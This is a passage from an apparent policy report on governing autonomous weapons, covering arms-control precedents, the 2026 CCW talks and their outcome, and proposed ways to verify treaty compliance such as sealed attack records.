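Very little of this applies to weapons with learned targeting. The model that guides a drone is on board, so an attack on a distant data centre would not disable it. No government is likely to regard a rival's model for detecting lorries as a threat to its existence. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and do not propose restraint in this area.

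The objections to MAIM apply to autonomous weapons better than the proposal itself does. If states can hardly agree on when a huge data centre has crossed a line, they will find it even harder to agree on when a software setting on a small drone has. The two issues are also indirectly connected. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race for superintelligence would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

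### What nuclear arms control teaches

Nuclear history is more useful as evidence about negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits even though they were bitter enemies. Fujimoto and Benz explain that both tried for years to gain an advantage through larger warheads, several warheads on each missile and better defences. Each advance gave the other side a reason to respond, until both governments saw that the competition was making them less secure.

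Nuclear arms control developed slowly. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946. The first agreements to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles and missile defences came in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, followed in 1987, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

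Fear of nuclear war helped produce some of these agreements. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But a crisis can also prevent agreement. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the SALT II arms treaty, and the United States never ratified it. Supporters of rules for autonomous weapons therefore can't assume that a disaster would bring agreement.

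Nuclear arms control agreements do not necessarily last. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Fujimoto and Benz identify two further problems for anyone who wants to repeat this history with AI. Competing private companies lead its development, while governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI also changes so quickly that it may have moved on before negotiators finish. A treaty that named today's recognition models would soon be useless, but limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate would stay useful for longer because they don't depend on how the software works.

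The incentives differ as well. Both superpowers feared a nuclear war that would destroy them. An army that uses autonomous drones to get past jamming expects to gain while its enemy suffers, so it has less reason to accept limits. Rivals might reasonably start with limits where a mistake could hurt both sides, such as near nuclear forces or in a disputed strait, because their shared interest is greater there.

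### Closer precedents

Fujimoto and Benz chose the nuclear comparison partly because nuclear weapons have the longest record of agreements between rival superpowers. For weapons that kill a few people at a time, bans on non-nuclear weapons are often a better guide.

| Ban | What it forbids | The weapon's status at the time | Position of the major powers | How well it has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
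| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness | Prototypes and early models | China, Russia and the United States have joined | Very well |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | First their use, then also their development, production and possession | Used on a huge scale in the First World War | All three have joined | Mostly well, with serious violations |
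| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | In use around the world | None of the three has joined | Well among most members until 2025 |

#### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent because states agreed to it before armies used the weapons widely. Negotiators also managed to ban one use of lasers without banning the technology itself. The ban, a protocol to the CCW, applies to lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure distance or disable sensors.

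Armies gave up little when they accepted the ban on blinding lasers. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and most people find deliberate blinding repugnant. Autonomous drones would be much harder to give up. The laser ban is a better precedent for a narrow rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, than for a general one.

#### Chemical weapons

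States banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, after gas killed around 90,000 people in the First World War. Many states kept stockpiles in case others broke the rule, and states did not ban possession until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The convention now has 193 members, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model for governing autonomous weapons because it covers materials that also have civilian uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water but can also suffocate people. The convention therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, and allows them for industry, medicine and other peaceful work in types and quantities that suit those uses. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise allow a recognition model that finds people after an earthquake but ban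 the same model in an armed drone. However, checking the purpose of software is harder than inspecting a chemical plant.

The convention has also not stopped all use of chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after the Ghouta attack, and its forces went on using chlorine and sarin. International investigators documented these violations, and several governments punished Syria with sanctions or air strikes. Even so, the ban has made chemical weapons rare and risky to use. A ban that did the same for autonomous weapons would be a considerable achievement.

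#### Anti-personnel mines

Mines are the closest precedent because they are simple autonomous weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened its rules on mines in 1996 but did not ban the weapons. Canada and other dissatisfied governments then negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Because these governments did not need consensus, they could write a strong text, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

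For more than 25 years, the mine ban worked better than many sceptics expected. Members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States restricted its own use for long periods even though it did not join. The ban worked partly by making mines disreputable, and many armies also decided they could do without them.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five of its neighbours to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, January 2026 for Finland and February 2026 for Poland. Their governments argued that they could not give up a cheap way to slow an invasion when Russia, the likely invader, had not promised to do the same and had used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. Ukraine, which had received American anti-personnel mines in 2024, announced in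 July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

About 160 states remain members of the mine ban, but the countries that left had an urgent military reason to want mines, and those are the countries whose restraint matters most. The same governments have strong reasons to want autonomous drones. If Russia stays outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, its neighbours may refuse to join or may leave when they feel threatened.

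Negotiators could make a treaty harder to leave. The mine ban treaty requires six months' notice, and a state at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. This rule encourages a worried government to leave before a war starts, as five states did. A longer notice period might keep some members in, but a government that fears invasion may then decline to sign.

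## The international talks and the text agreed in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The convention is a short framework, and the rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 government experts agreed on what an instrument on autonomous weapons might contain, and in November the parties gave themselves two years to write one. They have not agreed whether it will be legally binding.

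### From informal meetings to a common text

The parties decided in 2013 to discuss the subject, and experts first met informally in Geneva in May 2014. After two more informal meetings, the parties created the GGE in 2016, and it has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles. They confirm that IHL applies, that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, and that states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. They do not ban any weapon or specify how much control a person must have.

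In 2023 the group received a harder task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same document as governments that wanted at most guidelines.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as states commented. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on it over three years, and he held many informal consultations in between. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes one of these consultations, held in January 2026 for observers, including campaigners and states outside the convention.

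Support for starting treaty negotiations grew while the experts argued over wording. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) reported that 42 states declared themselves ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states in August 2026, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put the total at 76 by the end of the final session, including 70 parties. Those 70 are about 55% of the parties, enough to win a vote, but the CCW does not vote on such matters.

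The final session was due to end on Friday 4 September 2026. That evening the Chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline without formally missing it. The session finished in the early hours of Saturday, which is why official records date the agreement to 4 September, while The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, dates it to 5 September.

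### What the September 2026 elements contain

The UN's disarmament office lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). In den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties held every five years. His summary of the five parts is in a machine transcript of that presentation, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

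| Part | What the experts agreed on |
|---|---|
| Characterisation | A description of LAWS based on what they can do |
| Law and prohibitions | IHL applies, some weapons are prohibited and others are subject to restrictions |
| Control | Control and human judgment are necessary to comply with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and states have measures for exercising them |
| Life cycle | States should reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life, and people must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects |
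| Accountability | Measures to keep people and states responsible |

The prohibitions closely follow existing law. The experts' December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), differs in wording from the final report. It prohibited weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It also prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. Both rules would apply without any new instrument.

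A third prohibition in the December draft is more useful for regulating learned targeting. It prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, as IHL requires in the circumstances. Suppose an army has tested a weapon's target recogniser only on bare ground, then uses the weapon to attack lorries among factories, where the recogniser's error rate could be many times higher. The commander does not know what the weapon will hit, so the attack would arguably break this rule even if it killed no civilians. In a working paper written before the last session, the ICRC (2026) specifically recommended keeping the corresponding paragraph.

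The December draft's life-cycle measures called for states to carry out legal reviews, repeat them after modifications that significantly affect targeting, test weapons in realistic conditions, and train the people who use them. The draft also called for measures against dataset bias and automation bias. The final text still includes legal reviews. On accountability, the draft called for understandable controls, investigations of possible violations, and responsibility that cannot be transferred to a machine. On 3 September the Chair reworded two paragraphs near the end to allow for differences in states' obligations, and cut one of them back to avoid "interfering in internal matters".

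### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons to which all the other elements apply. Shortly before the report was adopted, the Chair read out the group's understanding of the paragraph, which is recorded in a United Nations transcript. Because the paragraph uses the words "is capable of", it covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, whatever its designers intended and whatever its main function. The experts had considered proposals to refer to purpose or primary function but did not accept them. Ireland had warned that a reference to design would create a loophole, presumably because a manufacturer could say it had designed a drone's search mode for reconnaissance.

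An exclusion that was not in the December draft applies when people have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The Chair explained that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a formation. A class of objects within which the weapon decides what to attack is not such a group.

| Weapon and use | Who chooses | Covered by paragraph 25? |
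|---|---|---|
| A drone locked onto one tank, with no ability to search for others | An operator chose the tank | No |
| A munition sent at a tank formation that officers have identified | Officers chose the group, and the munition picks tanks within it | No |
| A munition that searches an area for any tank | Officers chose the area and the type, and the munition chooses the tank | Yes |

The American directive draws much the same line for the last two cases. The first case becomes difficult if the drone also has a search mode. It can then select targets, which brings it within the paragraph, but a person has picked this particular tank, which seems to take it out again. The Chair's insistence on capability favours including the drone. Including it would make the rule harder to evade and would add little burden for an army, because an operator who marks a tank has already exercised most of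 the judgement that the other elements require.

The second case depends on time. Brazil, Ireland and others wanted the exclusion to account for this, because an officer's knowledge of a target gets worse the longer a weapon flies and the further it travels. If the tanks scatter, as in the earlier drone swarm example, the munition may no longer be attacking the group that the officers saw. Several delegations and the ICRC preferred the phrase "group of specific targets". In a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh explained that this phrase would require a human to have determined each target in the group. South Korea thought the experts could keep the Chair's wording if they agreed on what it meant. The Chair's explanation on the last day clarified who must choose the group, but not how long the choice remains valid.

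The experts also argued about the word "lethal". South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to the opening of the paragraph. Panama replied that IHL protects people from injury as well as death, and protects civilian objects from damage. According to the Chair, the words "is capable of" also govern the manner of engagement. A drone that can kill would therefore still be covered by the paragraph on a mission where it only destroys an unattended radar.

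### What changed between December and September

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | "International law, in particular IHL" | Became the international law applicable in armed conflict, according to the Chair, or only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch |
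| Manufacture and transfer | States must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody can use lawfully | The Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account at these stages | The final text has no references to design and development |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | The final text has no reference to ethics |

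Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to provisions that most states supported. It adds that the final text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These were not in the December draft but had been added by the start of the last session, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep them. This may be the most serious loss for learned targeting, because a reference to traceability, for instance, would have given investigators a basis for asking a government which version of a model selected a target.

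#### The word "human"

The new phrase on control is almost the same as the old one, but "human" now describes only the judgement. Israel supported the change, telling the experts that "human judgment and control", taken as a single idea, is easily read as ongoing control over a weapon in operation. Singapore objected to a related proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout an operation. It said nobody could usefully do so against a missile that arrives within seconds.

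The other side feared that unless control had to be human, software alone could count as control. Portugal argued that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that states need other controls besides human ones, including some built into the weapon itself. One example is a boundary in a drone's navigation software, which may well protect a village better than a tired supervisor does.

Campaigners probably exaggerate the importance of the word order. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. It matters more whether the measures that put this requirement into practice are compulsory. The ICRC said that all of them are, including limits on area and duration, though their details will vary. Canada said that the measures are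 neither existing nor cumulative obligations. If Canada is right, a commander could limit a drone's area but not its flight time and still comply with the text.

One measure in the December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A model that learned in flight to treat a new kind of vehicle as a target would violate this measure. A provision on mission parameters was still in the text on the last day, when Türkiye commented on it.

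#### Which law applies

Human Rights Watch says the final text now refers only to international humanitarian law, but the Chair says that control and human judgment serve to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Britain had supported similar wording, proposed by the United States, because it matches the convention's preamble and would cover all relevant obligations. Bangladesh had wanted the broader December phrase so that nobody could exclude human rights law or the law on state responsibility.

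The Chair's phrase allows for Bangladesh's argument, because parts of human rights law continue to apply during war. The phrase is less helpful outside armed conflict. If police used an autonomous weapon against rioters, the text would not clearly cover the case under either reading.

#### Manufacture and transfer

According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because of the word "shall". Some delegations would not accept it because it sounds like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He said that the paragraph could return in negotiations on an instrument. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision, and Armenia regretted the lack of any reference to transfers and to the risk that weapons will be diverted. Existing export controls have large gaps for small drones,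 and the deleted paragraph would have been a first step towards closing them.

### Türkiye's reading

Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It reads "must" in the text as restating duties that each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so in its view the paragraph on legal reviews does not impose Article 36 on it. It also denied that accepting the text amounts to recognising these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It said that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data.

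Türkiye is almost certainly right about the legal effect of the document itself. The mandate left the nature of any instrument open, and France and Portugal, which were far more enthusiastic about the text, also reminded the meeting that it was not a treaty. The point about customary law is more contentious, because lawyers look for evidence of what states believe the law already requires, and a document that 128 governments accepted would normally be useful evidence. Türkiye's statement reduces its value, at least as evidence of what Türkiye believes.

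### The two rules the ICRC wanted

The ICRC asked states to keep the existing elements and to add two rules to any binding instrument. The first would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and the second would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Neither rule appears in the Chair's summary or in Human Rights Watch's account of the final text.

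The second rule would exclude objects that are military only because of their use, purpose or location, such as a school that soldiers are using as a barracks. The ICRC told the experts that such objects are much more likely to be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. An earlier version of the rolling text included this limit, but the December draft referred only to "military objects", which could include the school. The limit would prevent errors caused by out-of-date information about how people are using a building, but not errors about what an object is, such as when a recogniser mistakes a baker's lorry for an army lorry.

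The ban on targeting people would rule out a gun that fires by itself at anyone who approaches a base, and the quadcopters that reportedly hunted soldiers near Bakhmut. It would not stop an autonomous weapon from attacking a tank with a crew inside, because the tank is the target.

Opponents of a ban can point out that enemy soldiers are lawful targets and that an army may already kill them with artillery, which has no target recognition at all. In a trench line that civilians left years ago, a weapon that attacks only people carrying rifles may look like an improvement. But recognition models are bad at detecting that a soldier has surrendered or been wounded. Artillery cannot detect surrender either, so the argument for a ban is strongest for weapons that find and pursue individuals. There is a legal precedent for such a ban, since the law prohibits blinding lasers even against soldiers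 whom the enemy may lawfully shoot.

The ICRC's formula applies to use as well as design, so it would also cover a drone built to target vehicles and later given software that finds people. Human Rights Watch also supports the ban, but told the experts on 1 September that the ban could wait for the negotiations. This was a sensible tactic, since insisting on the ban that week would probably have meant losing the whole text.

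### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The experts left the next step to the Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. They recommended that it endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. States had already told the preparatory committee in September what they wanted from it:

- **Austria** wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. It said that another mandate merely to deliberate would not solve anything.
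- **Britain** wanted a new mandate that would build on the report and "command broad support". It did not call for a treaty.
- **China** hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus.
- **Russia** wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It repeated its view that existing law is enough.

European governments had no single position. Switzerland told the experts that the draft of 3 September was the minimum needed to move beyond deliberation, while France stressed that the experts had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

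At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Russia objected, and the talks continued until just before five on Saturday morning. The United States also opposed binding rules, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

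| | Mandate of 2023 | Proposal of the seven states | Mandate of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Formulate elements of an instrument | Negotiate a treaty | "Elaborate by consensus" an instrument |
| Time allowed | Until the 2026 Review Conference | One year | Two years, until 2028 |
| Legally binding? | Left open | Yes | Left open |

The president of the conference, Julien Thoni, said that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it had one. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and it could vote if it had to. Neither is true under the new mandate on autonomous weapons.

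The consensus rule largely explains this result. A state that is content with no agreement can hold out longest, and Russia sees no need for an agreement. It lost nothing by accepting a mandate that left the legal status open and kept its veto over the final text. The states that wanted a treaty had more to lose, because the expert group's mandate was about to expire. If they had refused the weaker wording, the CCW might have stopped working on the subject.

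Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, describes the outcome as a postponement. That is fair on binding rules, but the parties did move from listing the parts of an instrument to writing one. Thoni expects the work to clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which ones states can regulate. The CCW's record gives little reason for optimism. According to The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, it has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its most recent protocol dates from 2003 and deals mainly with clearing up unexploded munitions.

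### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, has voted on autonomous weapons each year since 2023.

| Year | Votes in favour | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | Informal consultations in New York |
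| 2025 | 156 | Completion of the CCW's elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, Anews reported. Support has stayed around 160 states while the requests have become more demanding (the wording of the 2025 request is from Stop Killer Robots, 2025), which suggests that the majority is firm. But the resolutions are not binding, and a vote for talks commits a government to very little. The opposition also gained its most important member when the United States, which had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, voted against in 2025. Russia voted against in all three years.

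### Declarations that bind nobody

Some governments have meanwhile worked on voluntary commitments that cover military AI as a whole. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), first held in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among the 35.

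The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had joined by late 2024. Their commitments include carrying out legal reviews, testing systems for their intended uses, training operators to avoid automation bias, and keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Many of these commitments resemble the life-cycle measures in the CCW drafts.

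These declarations have a clear advantage over the September elements because they also apply to decision-support systems. The elements would not cover software that recommends a school as a target to an officer who then approves the strike. But the declarations are voluntary, so a government can abandon them without notice or explanation. Russia and China have not joined the American declaration, so it does not limit two of the armies that worry its members most.

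### Whether to leave the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could stop waiting for consensus and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with mines in 1997 and later with cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. After the CCW failed to agree on a ban on cluster munitions, Norway invited willing states to Oslo in February 2007, and these states signed a treaty in December 2008.

States that favour negotiations could also turn to the General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a special UN conference. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Within the CCW, Article 8 allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol, and the 70 parties that favour negotiations are enough for that. But Russia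 could insist that such a conference also decide by consensus, which would again allow a single state to block agreement.

The main argument for leaving the CCW is that a group of willing states could agree on a stronger text sooner. They could restore the paragraph on transfers, add the ICRC's two rules and finish before 2028. Speed matters because armies are likely to become more attached to these weapons the longer they use them. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus, and Stop Killer Robots has pointed to the CCW's longstanding difficulty in agreeing on bold action. In November 2025 the parties' annual meeting, planned for three days, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

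The argument for staying in the CCW is that the states that build the weapons take part in its talks. Russia calls it the best platform and says that discussion elsewhere would be "counterproductive". Britain considers it uniquely suited to the subject because it brings together legal, military and technical expertise. If Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Türkiye and the United States stayed out of a new treaty, it would not bind most of the countries that have used or made the weapons described so far. Treaties negotiated outside the CCW can influence states that never join them, as the mine ban did for years, but the recent withdrawals from that ban show how much this influence can weaken when states face a threatening neighbour.

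The major powers' participation is less valuable if they use it only to weaken the text, and a weak instrument that everyone accepts does not necessarily lead to a strong one. In 2011 about 50 states blocked a CCW protocol on cluster munitions because it would have permitted many weapons that the Oslo treaty had already banned. They could refuse it because they already had a better treaty. Supporters of rules for autonomous weapons have no such treaty yet, so they have good reason to start preparing one before 2028 while they continue to work in Geneva. They could begin with the December draft, and Russia would have more reason to compromise if it thought that they might leave the Geneva talks.

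## How compliance with a treaty could be checked

An inspector usually can't tell from a drone's hardware whether it needs an operator's approval to attack, because the same airframe, camera and computer can work either way, depending on the software. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, a lethal robot may differ from a non-lethal one by only a few lines of code. Nuclear inspectors can at least measure something physical, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off.

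Inspecting the software would be of limited help. Armed forces would consider it far too intrusive, and Türkiye has said that nothing in the September 2026 elements obliges states to share source code or training data. Even if inspectors found no autonomous mode, the owner could load a different version as soon as they left. A learned recogniser also contains no list of rules for an inspector to read.

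### Sealing a record of each attack

The main proposal for getting round this problem is for inspectors to check, after each attack, that it was under human control. Gubrud and Altmann, two members of an academic group called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A treaty would require a person to order every attack, with exceptions for defences against incoming missiles. Armed forces would record each attack and keep the records, but give inspectors a short code that would reveal any later change to them.

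The code is a cryptographic hash, which a public formula calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody can work out the file from the hash. With SHA-256, a common formula, a forger would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts (a 78-digit number) to find another file with the same hash.

Suppose a remotely piloted drone fires a missile at a lorry and kills several villagers. A neighbouring government claims that the drone chose the lorry by itself. Under the proposal, the dispute would go like this:

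1. Before the flight, the state has registered the drone with the treaty's inspectors. The drone and its control station each carry a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public. The operator and the commander unlock the weapon with personal keys that identify them.
2. At 14:03:07 the operator selects the lorry and orders the attack. The control station saves the images on the screen, a video of the operator's hands and the commands. Its glass box stores a hash of this record with the time.
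3. At 14:03:09 the drone fires. Its own glass box stores the time and a hash of the drone's data. The control station sends its hash to the drone, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. On their next visit, inspectors copy the hashes and times from both boxes.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for the original record. They calculate its hash again, compare it with their copy, and check that the order came before the shot.

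If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it, and the times show that that control station sent an order before the shot. If they don't match, or the state says it has lost the record, the state needs to explain why, but neither fact proves that the drone acted alone.

The delay before a record is opened protects military secrets. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) expects it to last months, though probably not much more than a year. An opened record would still reveal how good the drone's camera is and how its crew works.

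Inspectors could also open records at random. If 1% of a state's records are false in a way that inspectors would recognise, opening about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the state has made 10,000 attacks or a million. This follows from the same rule of three that applies to weapons tests.

### What a sealed record cannot show

A hash can reveal later changes to a record, but not whether the record was false when it was made. A state could feed old video into the control station, or let software give the order while a soldier pretends to give it on camera. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. An unregistered weapon leaves no sealed record, so opening more records would not reveal it.

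The record would help somewhat against careless approval. It could show that an officer looked at a target for 20 seconds before approving the attack. Outsiders have been unable to establish this in the dispute over Lavender. The record would not show whether the officer thought about what he saw, or whether the target came from an old database entry, as in Minab.

Cheap attack drones are harder to fit into the scheme because they destroy their glass boxes on impact. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station before it strikes, and that the station seal both records. But jamming often cuts the link in the last seconds. The record might then show that the operator marked a tank but not that the drone then switched to a tractor. Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. This argument is more convincing for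 a large reusable drone than for one that costs $300.

The scheme also assumes a stricter rule than states have agreed on. The September 2026 elements do not clearly require a person to order each attack, so a commander might lawfully send a drone to search a stretch of road for 20 minutes. There would then be no individual order to record. The scheme could be adapted to seal the commander's limits, the version of the recognition model and the drone's flight path. Inspectors could then check whether the drone stayed within its limits, but not whether the limits were sensible.

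### Other ways of checking

| Method | What inspectors observe | How cheating would show | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Hashes, then selected records | A mismatch, a missing record or a shot before the order | Images and tactics, after a delay |
| Limits on visible features | Size, range, numbers and type of warhead | A forbidden type or too many weapons | Few |
| Declarations | Lists and photographs of weapons | An undeclared type on a base or in wreckage | The size and make-up of the force |
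| Inspections of factories and tests | Production lines, trials and exercises | Weapons without a control link, or trials without operators | Production methods and performance |
| Exchange of legal-review practice | Procedures, and perhaps findings | Rarely, unless a weapon's conduct contradicts its review | Weaknesses found in tests, if states share them |
| Investigation after incidents | Wreckage, stored data, reaction times and numbers | Evidence that contradicts the state's account | The design of captured weapons, and sometimes intelligence sources |

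The easiest rule to verify would be a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and the places where weapons attach. Altmann would prefer this ban but accepts that too many countries already own such vehicles. A treaty could still set narrower limits on visible features. A limit on battery size would restrict how long a drone can search, which would partly enforce a time limit without anyone inspecting its software. A treaty could also forbid drones without a control link from carrying fragmentation warheads, which are mainly for killing people. However, soldiers can change a battery or a warhead within minutes, and no inspector could count weapons that a country makes by the million.

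Altmann models declarations on the exchange of military data in Europe under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and a related agreement. States supplied photographs of each type of major weapon and, for tanks, the weight and gun calibre. Such lists help an inspector notice a weapon that should not be there, but they are much less useful for detecting an undeclared mode in a declared weapon.

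Inspectors could look for tests of that mode. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need so much development and testing that a state could hardly hide it. Their argument is still good for swarms that coordinate attacks on ships or bases. It is weaker for small drones, since volunteers built the first Molniyas in garages and developers can train models in simulation. A former minister, not inspectors, told the public about Ukraine's autonomous tests in Crimea.

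The least intrusive method is for states to share how they conduct legal reviews of weapons, but this barely counts as verification because a state can describe an excellent procedure and not follow it. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, argues that the high cost of assessing these weapons gives states a strong incentive to share information. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, go further for cyber weapons, proposing that states deposit their findings with the ICRC within 90 days of a weapon being ready for use. Investigators could then compare the deposited review with how the weapon later behaves.

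Investigations after incidents have already produced results, as in Zaporizhzhia. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person and for more drones adapting to events than operators could control. A state could hide fast reactions by programming a delay, but would lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

Kallenborn also treats a captured drone's inability to receive commands as strong evidence that it was autonomous, and the lack of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that it was not. Both clues are weaker than he suggests, since a drone without a receiver may be flying a preset route, and the autonomous Harpy needs no AI chip. He acknowledges that encryption and self-destruct devices can defeat investigators.

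### From data centres to drones

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns much larger systems than those used for targeting. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed these layers for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they note that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military purposes.

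*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how quickly detection gets harder as a facility shrinks. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can recognise. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the facility fits into a 12-metre container. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. The paper also leaves out consumer chips, but a developer can train a vehicle recogniser on a few consumer graphics cards, so even a large improvement in satellite detection would not reveal such training.

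Fujimoto and Benz suggest limits on the computing power used for military AI, though they present the link between computing power and risk as a hypothesis for researchers to test. That link seems unlikely to hold for target recognition, where even a small model can be dangerous.

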